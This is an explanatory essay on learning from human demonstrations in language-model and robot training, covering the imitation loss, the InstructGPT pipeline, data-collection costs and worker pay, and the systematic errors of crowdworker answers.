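# The limits of human demonstrations as training data for language models and robots

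## How a model learns from a demonstration

In learning from demonstration, people perform a task, a computer records what they do, and a model learns to reproduce the record. A demonstration can be a written answer to a question, or the log of a robot arm that a person steers by hand. Roboticists have used the method since the 1980s, and by 2022 it had become a regular stage in training language models. It is attractive largely because nobody has to define a good result. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of humour, where it is very hard to state criteria for scoring how funny a reply is. Some people can still write a funny reply. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning robots, mentions the similar case of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

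Researchers call the trained model a policy when they treat it as a rule for choosing the next action from what it observes. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. For language models, the same procedure is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the actions are pieces of words.

### A written answer

The standard historical example is InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI built from its language model GPT-3. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, whom they hired to write answers to prompts. Many of the prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions of the models. If a prompt asked for a story about a wise frog, the contractor worked out as well as possible what the customer wanted and wrote the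 story. Contractors had instructions to skip tasks that were very unclear. The prompt x and the finished text y then entered the dataset as a pair. The pair leaves out the contractor's reasons and discarded drafts. It also leaves out the customer's real intention, which Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge may differ from what the contractor took it to be.

Software next cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model takes a run of tokens and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

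p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) · p(y₂|x, y₁) · … · p(y_T|x, y₁ … y_{T−1})

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats this formula as a series of decisions. The text so far is the situation, the next token is the action, and the full answer is the resulting path. On this reading, a sentence and an arm movement pose the same kind of learning problem, so one account can cover both.

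The imitation loss is the number that training makes smaller. For N demonstrations it is the average of −log p(y|x):

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ|xᵢ)

At each position, the model receives the demonstrator's words up to that point and predicts the next one. Under this method, called teacher forcing, the model never has to continue from its own mistakes.

This example illustrates the loss with invented numbers. The prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the demonstrator wrote "It is Canberra", which for simplicity counts as three tokens.

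| Token | Probability before training | −ln p | Probability after some training | −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| is | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Canberra | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Whole answer | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.27 | 1.31 |

The probabilities multiply and the losses add, so a product of 0.10 corresponds to a total loss of 2.30. Each training step raises the model's internal score for the demonstrated token in proportion to one minus its current probability, and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to that token's probability. The upward push is therefore 0.75 for "Canberra" at the start but only 0.20 for "is", so the model learns little from words it already expected.

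### A teleoperated grasp

Teleoperation means steering a robot by hand or by body tracking while a computer records the robot's sensor readings and commands. In one common arrangement, the operator moves a light "leader" arm, and software sends its joint positions to a "follower" arm that does the work. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a free software library that handles this transfer and stores the result in a common format that contains camera images, sensor and motor readings, a text description of the task, and the recording rate.

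*Low-Cost Mobile Bimanual Manipulation for Long-Horizon Toilet Cleaning* (2026) describes a dataset in this format, with 250 demonstrations recorded at 30 frames a second. Each frame contains the images from the wrist and head cameras, the joint states of both arms, the speed of the wheeled base, and a target action taken from the position of the leader arm. Most of the demonstrations last about a minute and a half, so each of those yields about 2,700 pairs of situation and action. The whole dataset contains about 720,000 pairs.

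When an operator uses a leader gripper to close a follower gripper on a sponge, the follower's fingers stop when they touch the sponge, but the leader's may keep closing. The commanded position then differs from the measured one. If the robot's motors pull harder the further they are from the commanded position, this gap sets the strength of the grip. A dataset that kept only the follower's measured position would omit the gap. For such reasons, Gao and colleagues insist that recorded commands, measured motion and inferred actions stay distinguishable.

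The robot form of the loss, as Gao and colleagues write it, is

L(θ) = −E[log π_θ(a | h, g)]

where E is the average over the recorded data, h is the history of observations, g the task (for instance a line of text), a the operator's action or a short run of actions, and π_θ the policy with its adjustable parameters θ. With h and g in the place of the prompt and a in the place of the next token, this is the loss of the language model again. Joint angles are continuous quantities, however, and for these many systems use the squared distance between the predicted and the recorded action. Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues (2025), in *Ratatouille*, a study of robots that move among people, set out both forms. They are close relatives: if the policy's prediction is a bell curve of fixed width around a central value, then −log π equals the squared error times a constant, plus another constant. Newer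 policies build up an action from random noise in several steps and have losses of their own. The operator's recorded action is the target there too.

### What the loss does not contain

Neither formula includes a term for whether the answer is true or the task succeeds. Suppose the untrained model in the table gives "Sydney" the same probability as "Canberra", 0.25. If a demonstrator wrongly writes "It is Sydney", the loss is still 2.30, and training raises the probability of "Sydney" as strongly as it would have raised that of "Canberra". A model that would have answered "The capital is Canberra" also gets no credit for being right, because the recorded answer begins with "It".

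The loss also does not distinguish grave errors from trivial ones. Chaudhari and colleagues criticize next-token training on web text for this, and SFT generally keeps the same objective. For the robot, a joint angle that is off by 0.05 radians adds 0.0025 to the squared error, whether the hand is crossing empty air or about to touch the sponge. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) points out that the usual objective weighs every situation–action pair equally. Longer phases of a task therefore count for more. If the reach lasts three seconds and the closing of the gripper half a second, the reach supplies 90 pairs and the closing 15, even though the grasp succeeds or fails during the closing.

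Good demonstrations are not enough for a policy to succeed, because real policies copy imperfectly and their small errors can build up over many steps. Gao and colleagues cite the robomimic study, which compared six learning methods on eight manipulation tasks and found that a low loss on held-out recordings did not guarantee that the robot completed the task. Ouyang and colleagues found a similar gap between loss and human preference in text models. Their SFT models began to overfit after one pass through the data, as measured by loss on held-out demonstrations, yet people preferred the outputs of models that had trained for longer. They made 16 passes and picked the final model by a learned score of human preference instead of by that loss.

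The loss does not measure the quality of a demonstration, so developers have to judge quality themselves when they choose the demonstrators and the records. Ouyang and colleagues screened their contractors and wrote them detailed instructions, and a robotics team can throw out recordings in which the operator dropped the object. The optimiser then treats all the remaining data as correct. Models do outperform their demonstrators under some conditions, but the loss by itself is not designed to produce this result.

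### The kinds of human signal

A full demonstration is the most complete training signal a person can give, because it sets a target for every step. Other signals provide less information, or provide it at other points.

In a partial rewrite, a person edits part of a model's draft and leaves the rest unchanged. The engineer can then use the corrected text as an ordinary SFT target, which makes the unchanged sentences targets too, even though no person wrote them. Alternatively, the engineer can pair the draft with the corrected text, with the corrected text marked as the better version.

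The robot counterpart is the intervention, in which an operator takes over from a running policy, corrects it and hands control back. Fifty of the 250 toilet-cleaning demonstrations are of this type. The team first trained an existing robot model, π₀, on the other 200, then let it run while an operator could take control at any moment through the same teleoperation interface. The corrections start from situations the policy got itself into, which a competent operator working alone might seldom reach. Gao and colleagues want the log to record the policy's proposed motion separately from the action the robot executed, and to note why the person stepped in, because pulling the arm back to protect a cup is a different lesson from showing how to finish washing it.

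A comparison is a judgement that one of two outputs is better. Comparisons are convenient to collect because the person doesn't have to write or move anything. But Chaudhari and colleagues note that each one conveys little, since it judges the complete text without explaining why or showing where the text went wrong. If both outputs are wrong, the comparison only ranks one wrong answer above the other.

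A video without action labels shows a person performing the task but contains no commands that a robot could execute. In terms of the loss, h is present in some form but a is missing, so the policy has nothing to predict until someone infers the actions. Gao and colleagues list two other uses for the frames, learning visual features and predicting what happens next.

### The order of training

A modern language model is trained on these signals only after pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token of an enormous body of text, mostly from the internet. People wrote this text, but hardly any of it answers a user's request. The model then goes through SFT on demonstrations, followed by training on comparisons or some other form of reward, an order that InstructGPT made familiar.

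Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for the demonstrations. For the next stage, with about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine model outputs at a time, and each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. On the pairs the team trained a reward model, a network that gives an answer y to a prompt x a single score r(x, y). Its loss for one pair is −log σ(r_better − r_worse), where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the better answer leads by one point, σ is 0.73 and the loss 0.31, and the loss shrinks as the lead grows. In the third stage, on about 31,000 prompts without any human answers, reinforcement learning adjusted the SFT model so as to increase

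r(x, y) − β log(π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x))

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the SFT model, and β sets its size. The final version also mixed in some pretraining text to prevent worse performance on other tasks. The demonstrations still affect training after the supervised stage, because the SFT model is both the starting point for reinforcement learning and the reference for the penalty. They also set the zero point of the reward, which the team shifted so that the contractors' own answers scored 0 on average.

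Contractors ranked plain GPT-3 lowest, then GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt, then the SFT model, and ranked the models trained with all three stages highest. They preferred InstructGPT's outputs to the SFT baseline's about 73% of the time. These contractors came from the group whose preferences the reward model had learned to predict, which should favor the last stage. But contractors who had produced no training data gave similar rankings, so this cannot fully explain the result. The result also doesn't show whether comparisons beat demonstrations at equal cost, because the later stages built on the SFT model and used more prompts.

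All of this took little computation compared with pretraining. SFT of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations a second), against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) concludes from this kind of comparison that the procedure mainly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had and has limited power to teach new ones. That seems right for InstructGPT but is too strong as a general rule. Zhao and colleagues hold that SFT can either adjust the style of a model that already has the ability or introduce ways of solving a problem that the model would hardly ever have produced on its own.

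By 2026 human demonstrations played a smaller part in this sequence. Zhao and colleagues describe a shift from fine-tuning on curated instruction-response pairs to multi-stage pipelines, in which the SFT targets may come from a stronger model and much of the later training rewards answers that a program can check. Robot learning has also added rewards and corrections, but it still relies heavily on teleoperated demonstrations because they record commands that a robot can execute.

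## What demonstrations cost in time and money

A teleoperated recording ties up a robot as well as its operator. A written answer needs only a keyboard, but someone has to read the question, write the answer and usually check it. One formula gives the rough cost of a usable demonstration in both cases:

C = w · t / u + k

Here w is the demonstrator's hourly wage, t is the hours spent on one item, u is the share of items the buyer can use, and k is the overhead per usable item, such as checking, equipment and preparing the record for training.

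People who film housework for training data earn $5 to $20 an hour, depending on the region, according to Yang's CNN report *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* (April 2026). Ravi Rajalingam, who founded the data company Objectways, told CNN that only about half of the footage his contractors submit is usable. At that rate, each usable hour requires about two submitted hours, which cost about $10 in wages at the low end and $40 at the high end. Reviewers also have to check the footage they reject. If reviewing costs $10 per submitted hour (an invented figure), it adds about $20 to the cost of each usable hour.

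The $40 applies only if the company pays for rejected footage. If it pays only for what it accepts, its wage bill falls to w · t, and the demonstrator earns nothing for the rejected hours. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* ("Ten yuan an hour: she sold herself to the robots"; 易, 2026) describes a platform of the Chinese company Mifeng that pays a base rate of 20 yuan, about $3, per valid hour. Daily bonuses can raise this to 45 yuan, but renting the recording device costs 19 to 39 yuan a day. Someone who films for eight hours at the base rate, with half the footage valid, earns 80 yuan and keeps 41 to 61 after rent, or between 5 and 8 yuan per hour of filming.

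### Writing an answer or comparing two

OpenAI timed both kinds of work in an early study of summaries, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). Labelers, the people who produce or judge training data, either summarized a book passage of about 600 tokens or chose the better of two model-written summaries. The first three columns of figures are the study's estimates in minutes, and the last gives the cost at an assumed wage of $20 an hour.

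| Task | Reading | Writing or judging | Total | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a summary | 2.5 | 4.0 | 6.5 | $2.17 |
| Compare two summaries | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 | $1.33 |
| Compare two, with three comparisons per reading | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 | $0.77 |

Judging takes less than half as long as writing, but the labeler has to read the passage either way, so a single comparison saves only about 40% of the total time. Most of the further saving comes from asking several questions about one passage. The comparisons in the last row actually took 1.8 minutes each, even less than estimated. Wu and colleagues suspect this is because the three comparisons involved only three summaries, which gave labelers less to read. With only three summaries, the answers also overlap. If a labeler prefers A to B and B to C, the third answer is predictable. The team also tried to spread the reading time over several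 demonstrations by asking for summaries of different lengths, but soon stopped because the summaries were so similar.

Wu and colleagues estimate that one comparison carries less than one bit of information, roughly the answer to a yes-or-no question, while a written summary may carry thousands. Even so, in their tests on sections of books, reinforcement learning on comparisons improved more with additional labels than behaviour cloning did, and its advantage was clearer when they measured human time instead of the number of labels. A plausible explanation is that most of the information in a summary concerns word choice, which often matters little, whereas a comparison is directly about quality. As with InstructGPT, however, the reinforcement learning started from a model trained on demonstrations, so the result applies only to labour added after that initial training.

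Cost also limited what OpenAI could learn from its previous study. Collecting the comparisons for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* took thousands of labeler hours, and Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) say this expense is why they did not collect an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations. Their supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts, at no cost to OpenAI. People preferred the models trained on comparisons, but this is little evidence of how the supervised models would have done with careful, paid demonstrations.

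Expert work tends to raise several terms of the formula at once. Suppose a chemist charges $100 an hour, takes an hour and a half to write a worked solution, and has a quarter of the solutions rejected. The wages come to 100 × 1.5 / 0.75 = $200 per usable solution. Having a second chemist spend half an hour checking each submission adds another $67. These numbers are invented, but they show why an expert demonstration can cost about a hundred times as much as a short summary even if the expert's wage is only five times as high.

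The advertised wage can also overstate what the demonstrator earns. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that many remote workers in Europe and the United States who train language models are not paid for their own training, meetings or breaks. One of them spent two hours preparing for a project that never took place. If he had then worked eight paid hours, his hourly pay would have been a fifth below the advertised rate.

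### Teleoperation and head-mounted cameras

For robots, equipment can cost more than labour. *AoE* (2026) estimates that it takes more than $50,000 to equip one person for teleoperation with industrial arms and specialized controls. Hand-held grippers with a camera attached cost $300 to $800, and virtual-reality headsets or motion-capture gloves cost more than $2,000. The teleoperation estimate is probably at the high end, because *AoE* proposes a cheaper alternative, a smartphone on a neck mount, and some teams use much cheaper arms. The difference is still large enough to matter. If each device lasts for 1,000 usable hours, equipment adds $50 to the cost of each hour with a $50,000 robot and 50 cents with a $500 gripper.

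Teleoperation also takes time that the recordings don't include, because someone has to reset the scene after each attempt, for example by putting the sponge back and making the surface dirty again. The toilet-cleaning dataset described earlier contains about 6 hours and 40 minutes of recordings. If each reset took as long as the demonstration before it, the team needed more than 13 hours, not counting failed attempts and repairs. A person who films her own housework doesn't have to reset anything and can go on to the next chore.

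To overcome this slowness, China's government supports dozens of centres where people operate robots all day, and CNN reports plans for at least 60. Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at the University of California, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that making data by hand has an "inherent slowness", so that even hundreds of people would need time to produce enough. Collecting data in real homes isn't obviously faster. Rest of World, a publication on technology outside the West, describes a customer in Beijing who paid 149 yuan ($22) for a three-hour visit by a data-collecting robot. The robot spent an hour folding about three pieces of clothing and another hour arranging shoes, while a human housekeeper did most of the chores.

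Recording demonstrations with a head-mounted camera avoids the cost of a robot, but companies must still sort the footage, blur faces, and label objects and movements before using it for training. According to EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026), an unnamed industry expert told the newsletter ChinaTalk that this preparation costs 500 to 700 yuan per hour of footage, while capture costs about 100 yuan. At those rates, capture is only an eighth to a sixth of the total, so lower wages for the people recording would save little. This is one person's estimate, reported second-hand, and it is hard to reconcile with the prices that 易 reports, 100 to 300 yuan an hour for data collected without a robot. The two may describe different products, since preparing footage to one customer's specifications costs more than selling a lightly processed recording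 to many. The footage also lacks the robot's commands, so an hour of it does not replace an hour of teleoperation.

### The market for filmed chores

Companies have entered the field quickly because getting started costs little. CNN reports that Micro1, a Californian data company, has about 4,000 contributors in 71 countries who send it more than 160,000 hours of video a month. That is about 40 hours each, in line with the company's minimum of 10 hours a week. If Micro1 rejected as much video as Objectways does, about 80,000 hours a month would remain. Arian Sadeghi, Micro1's vice president for robotics data, thinks robots will need "probably billions of hours", though he has an interest in a high figure because his company sells this kind of data. At its current rate, Micro1 would need more than 500 years to collect one billion hours.

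Other buyers and sellers also have large plans. JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, wants 10 million hours within two years from up to 600,000 people, or about 17 hours each if all of them take part. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, launched a platform in August 2026 that pays people to film chores, and 易 reports that it had received 37.5 million clips by October. Memories.ai, a start-up, buys footage from gig workers and has three frontier AI labs as customers (Shao, 2026, *In the Race for Robot Training Data*). Instawork, a staffing company that now supplies recordings of this kind, estimates that the industry collected 100,000 hours of robot training data in 2024 and 1 million in 2025, and projects 20 million for 2026. These are a seller's own estimates, but the other companies' plans make the 2026 projection less surprising.

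Pay depends heavily on where the demonstrator lives. The figures in the table come from the Los Angeles Times' *Why hundreds of people in L.A. are strapping cameras on their bodies* (2026), The Free Press' *I Lent My Apartment to an AI Company*, and an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News, *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs*. The Chinese rates come from Rest of World and 易.

| Work | Reported pay | Source |
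|---|---|---|
| Chores at home, Los Angeles | $80 for two hours of footage | Los Angeles Times |
| Cleaning and cooking in a client's flat, Brooklyn | about $30 an hour | The Free Press |
| Chores at home, Shandong | 20 yuan ($3) an hour | Rest of World |
| Chores at home, India | 250 rupees (just over $2) an hour | Hürriyet Daily News |
| Sewing in a Chinese clothing factory | 10 yuan an hour on top of the usual wage | 易 |

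The Los Angeles rate is twice the top of CNN's range, but it is paid per hour of footage, not per hour of work. The Star's *Why people in LA are strapping cameras to their bodies* (2026), a reprint of the Los Angeles report, adds that each recorded task must last between 2 and 15 minutes, and that some contributors need longer than they expected because reviewers reject some videos. One couple in Pasadena earned $1,200 each, but they were not paid for a cooking session because steam had blocked the view.

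Companies keep buying American footage at these prices because many of their customers want to sell robots to American households first, and cheaper footage from India is not always a substitute. Rajalingam mentions that kitchens and brooms differ between the two countries. In NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026), one of his employees points out that many Indians eat from steel plates, and that a robot that learned to grip those firmly might smash a ceramic one.

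A data company that records factory workers may pay almost nothing in wages, because the employer is already paying for the hours. NPR met Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons in a textile factory in Karur, in southern India. She works from about nine to six, six days a week, for $90 a month, or roughly 40 cents an hour. On three occasions, managers had told her to wear a camera. She learned from NPR's reporter that the recordings would train robots to do her job. "Nobody told me anything about it," she said. NPR found that some workers sign up for hourly pay, but that many others seem to be in her position. A data supplier in Dongguan told Rest of World that he pays factories for the recordings, and that some owners hesitate because they expect the cameras to slow their workers down.

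### How cost affects quality

Someone who earns a fixed sum p for each accepted item and spends t hours on it makes p/t an hour. Halving the time doubles the hourly income, as long as the item still passes the check, and taking more care than the check requires lowers it. Difficult tasks are unattractive because they take longer for the same pay. Wang Yanan, who collects robot data in a small Chinese city, says in Yicai Global's *Ordinary Folk in China Are Helping to Train Robots* that he usually earns 6,000 to 7,000 yuan a month, but only about 5,000 when tasks are fewer or harder.

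Paying by the hour of footage encourages people to fill time instead. Gao Bo, the woman in Shandong from the table above, films herself doing chores for six hours a day, and her flat is now spotless. Her hundredth recording of the same clean kitchen presumably adds little, and 易 says that repetitive footage in general has limited value. Rejection rules also affect what people film. The couple in Pasadena have stopped cooking steamy dishes on camera, so their footage now shows less steam, which any kitchen robot will encounter.

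OpenAI paid its summary labelers by the hour, not by the comparison. Hourly pay removes the direct reward for rushing, but labelers then need supervision. Stiennon and colleagues kept only labelers who reached a minimum speed and agreed often enough with the researchers, and took 10 to 20% of each labeler's questions from a shared pool to check their consistency. Wu and colleagues often had a second labeler comment in detail on the first one's work. Neither study compared hourly pay with pay per item, so the case against piece rates here is based only on the incentive to rush.

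On a fixed budget, every such check reduces the number of demonstrations. At $20 an hour, $10,000 buys about 4,600 of the short summaries timed above, or 2,300 if a second person spends as long reviewing each summary as the first spent writing it. Stiennon and colleagues faced the same choice when collecting comparisons between summaries. Taking the majority view of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77% but took three times the labour, and they usually collected only one label per comparison. They also found that discarding the less reliable labels generally made the reward model worse. These findings may not hold for demonstrations, because a model copies a demonstration's wording, whereas a comparison gives it only a verdict.

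A budget can also determine which tasks people demonstrate. Labelers for Wu and colleagues needed more than 12 hours on average to read a whole book and over an hour more to summarize it. Having them compare summaries instead would have saved little time, since they would still have had to read the book. The team therefore split each book into passages, and had people and models summarize the passages and then the summaries. In the time people needed for 100,000 of these small tasks, they could have summarized at most 2,000 whole books. The model produced sensible summaries of entire novels, but it often left out important details or missed the broader context. Splitting the books may have contributed to this, as may the model's limit of reading 2,048 tokens at a time.

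## Why answers written by unskilled crowdworkers are unreliable

A developer who wants many cheap demonstrations can hire crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks through an online platform, usually without training in the subject. Many of their answers are good, but minimizing the imitation loss trains the model to copy the bad ones too. Some kinds of mistake do far more damage than others.

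### Random slips and shared mistakes

Suppose 100 workers name the capital of Australia. Seventy write "Canberra", and the other 30 slip in different directions, with no wrong city getting more than 10 answers. The average loss over these answers is

L = −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ

where qᵢ is the share of workers who gave answer i and pᵢ is the model's probability for it. This is smallest when pᵢ = qᵢ, so training pushes the probability of "Canberra" towards 0.70. A model that always outputs its most probable answer is then right every time, although the workers were right only 70% of the time.

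Now suppose that 60 of the 100 workers believe Australia's capital is Sydney, because it is the largest city. The same model answers "Sydney" every time and does worse than the workers, 40% of whom were right. Another 10,000 answers from similar people would only reinforce the error. Pooling people's work does not cancel a systematic error, which is a mistake that many demonstrators share.

Random slips also do some harm. A model that samples from its probabilities, instead of always taking the top answer, would still repeat them 30% of the time. Most datasets also contain only one answer per prompt, so the slips have to cancel out across similar prompts, which works less well. More data still helps against them. A good overall score can also hide a systematic error, because workers who are right on 95% of prompts may all fail in the same way on the remaining 5%.

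Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) argue in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* that errors in complex writing tasks tend to be systematic, because they come from faulty reasoning or social biases. They do not measure what share of errors is systematic, but Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) document a clear case among reviewers of customer-support answers in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*. The reviewers marked 139 of 1,025 answers as faulty because their software garbled currency symbols that the original answers had displayed correctly.

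Assigning three to five reviewers to each answer did little to solve the problem. The team compared the reviewers' verdicts with those of an automatic judge, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.38 when one reviewer's flag was enough to count an answer as faulty, and only 0.43 when the team required three. Correcting the labels for garbled symbols and for missing information that reviewers had overlooked raised agreement to 0.62, with one flag still enough. This somewhat overstates the benefit of the correction, because the team changed labels only where the reviewers and the judge had disagreed.

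### Missing knowledge and too little time

Ye and colleagues asked one crowdworker to explain the concept of a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. The worker described a forest in nature that does not appear on maps. Workers had only one or two minutes per answer, so hurry may have contributed. More time would have helped a worker who suspected that the term was technical and looked it up, but not one who saw two ordinary English words and felt sure of their meaning.

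Even experienced people with plenty of time miss errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's contractors reviewed code into which other contractors had inserted errors. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and took about 50 minutes per review, but they caught substantially fewer of the inserted errors than ChatGPT did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this first to the reviewers making fewer comments, then to gaps in their knowledge, for instance of particular Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of the errors. If people with this background lack some of the knowledge a task needs, a crowdworker chosen without regard to subject will lack it more often.

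*Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2024), from the Chinese AI company Baichuan, calls it unrealistic and uneconomical to expect annotators always to write good answers to prompts that need expertise or creativity. The company labels each prompt by type and sends it to annotators who specialise in that type. For some creative tasks, it collects good existing essays and advertising copy instead of asking annotators to write, and has a model write the instruction that each text could have answered. The report gives no figures for how much either method improves on ordinary annotators.

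### Short and formulaic answers

The answers that Ye and colleagues collected were generally shorter than GPT-4's answers to the same kind of instruction. They see this as a sign that time pressure lowered the quality. That is plausible, but the workers might have written less than GPT-4 even without time pressure, and a short answer is sometimes better.

A model trained on answers that are too short learns to stop too early. Each answer in the training data ends with a marker, which the model learns to predict just as it learns to predict words. If a worker explains vaccination in one sentence, training makes the model more likely to end there, and the data lacks the second sentence that a more patient worker would have added.

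Missing steps cause a related problem in mathematics. A worker who knows that 17 × 24 is 408 may write only the result. The model must then learn to produce 408 in one step, instead of writing 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 and adding them. Lin and colleagues report that human annotators sometimes leave out such steps, and that answers to difficult number sequence problems can make a model worse if they omit the failed attempts. To fix this in mathematics, they give a model the reference answer and have it write out the steps. They tell the model that the reference is only 95% likely to be correct, so that it doesn't invent reasoning to justify a wrong answer.

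Repeated habits are harder to notice, because each answer looks fine alone. Suppose a worker has to write false statements about a series of texts and usually does it by inserting "not". A model can then classify most of this worker's statements correctly by looking for "not", without reading the text. If the same worker also wrote the test questions, the model will score well on those too. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) investigates this kind of bias in language understanding datasets, including MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge. A developer can expose such habits by testing the model on examples from workers who wrote none of the training data.

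### Answers pasted from a chatbot

Piece rates reward speed, so they also give crowdworkers a reason to have a chatbot write their answers. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) $1 to summarize a medical abstract in about 100 words (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They expected the task to take about four minutes, so a worker who pasted in a chatbot's summary in one minute would have earned four times the expected hourly pay.

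The team received 46 distinct summaries from 44 workers. To find out which ones came from a chatbot, it trained a classifier on summaries that people wrote before such tools were common and on summaries it generated with ChatGPT. The classifier labelled 99% of the held-out examples correctly. It labelled 21 of the new summaries (46%) as machine-written at a probability threshold of 50%, and 15 (33%) at a threshold of 98%. Workers' keystrokes supported the result. Five of the summaries involved no pasting, and the classifier labelled all five as human. Many workers pasted in parts of the abstract, so pasting alone is weak evidence of chatbot use, but of the 13 pasted summaries that shared almost no text with the abstract, the classifier labelled 10 as machine-written.

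With so few summaries, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 20% to 60%. The next month, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues narrowed this range by giving the same task to 168 workers on Prolific, a platform for research studies. They estimated that about a third had used a language model (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). They then split another 720 workers into groups to test ways of deterring this. The estimated rate was 28% without any countermeasure, and 16% when the instructions directly asked workers not to use a language model and the page either displayed the abstract as an image or blocked copying and pasting. Asking workers afterwards was unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 identified by the most precise clues admitted using a language model.

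Both estimates were made within a year of ChatGPT's release, for a task that is very easy to hand to a chatbot. Veselovsky and colleagues expected the figures to change as tools and habits changed.

Answers that workers paste from a chatbot may still be good. In the Prolific study, summaries that the classifier labelled as machine-written kept 40% of the abstract's essential keywords, against 31% for those it labelled as human. Directly asking workers not to use a chatbot also seems to have made the summaries worse, since even the human-labelled ones then kept fewer keywords. A chatbot's work may be enough for a developer who just wants a good summary, but the developer could have got it more cheaply from the chatbot directly. The machine-written summaries were also much more alike, scoring 46% on a measure of similarity against 27% for the human ones. If the chatbot makes a mistake, several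 workers may submit it, and their agreement then looks like independent confirmation even though their answers came from the same source.

### Misread instructions

The experiment on Prolific also showed that the wording of a request can matter. Asking some workers to do their best to summarize the abstract in their own words lowered the estimated use of language models by only about 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. A direct request not to use language models had a clearer effect. Some workers may have ignored the milder wording, and others may not have understood it as a ban on chatbots, particularly if they had read the chatbot's summary and agreed with it.

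This kind of misunderstanding is systematic, since everyone reads the same sentence, but it is also one of the easiest faults to fix. A developer can try the instructions on a few people, see how they interpret them, and rewrite them before collecting thousands of answers. Clear wording is not enough when workers can't or won't do everything the task requires. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic's crowdworkers were told that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only answers that were both helpful and honest. They still often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work. They could have checked by clicking, but Anthropic did not expect them to do much fact-checking.

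### How Anthropic recruited in 2022

Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote questions and requests to a model, and at each turn chose the better of two replies, or the more harmful one when the aim was to provoke bad behaviour. They did not write demonstrations, but their case is still useful because Bai and colleagues describe in unusual detail how they selected the workers and how well the selection worked.

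The team began with US-based MTurk workers who held the platform's "master" qualification. It also tried the general and international pools, but the quality was considerably lower in informal checks. From the most productive workers, roughly 20 people who accounted for about 80% of the data, it listed those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. Researchers judged this by reading samples of the writing and did not test whether the workers chose the right replies, because they assumed that people who wrote well would also judge well. The team also hired people on Upwork, a freelance platform, where hourly pay made it easier to encourage very good work, but MTurk workers were much faster and produced about 80% of the data.

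The assumption that good writers would also be good judges did not hold up well. When the team later compared verdicts on about 320 examples, researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. OpenAI's earlier study of summaries had reported 72% for single labelers, though on a different task. Screening for good prose had selected people who wrote interesting conversations, which was valuable, but it was a poor substitute for testing their judgement.

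The largest model that Anthropic trained on these choices agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, as one would expect if some of the workers' errors were random and cancelled out. But not all the errors cancelled out. On a separate set of examples, the model strongly preferred a confident account of American presidential elections to a reply that admitted not knowing. The account put the number of electors at 270 and the votes needed to win at 250, but the correct figures are 538 and 270. Workers who rarely check facts would tend to reward such answers, and a model would learn the preference from them. Bai and colleagues offer another possible reason, which is that the model had learned only from text written by other models, whereas people had written this example.

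Because 20 people supplied most of the data, the researchers could get to know them, talk to them in a shared chat channel and correct their pay when a slower model made their work take longer. But the interests and habits of those 20 people also recur many thousands of times in the dataset.

### Flaws that a second reader misses

Most developers check what workers submit, so the checkers' reliability matters as well. McAleese and colleagues tested this on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". They ran CriticGPT, a language model they had trained to find faults, on a large number of these answers. Whenever it flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the criticism at hand. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor reviewed "flawless" answers without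 any criticism, the rating fell as far in only 6% of cases.

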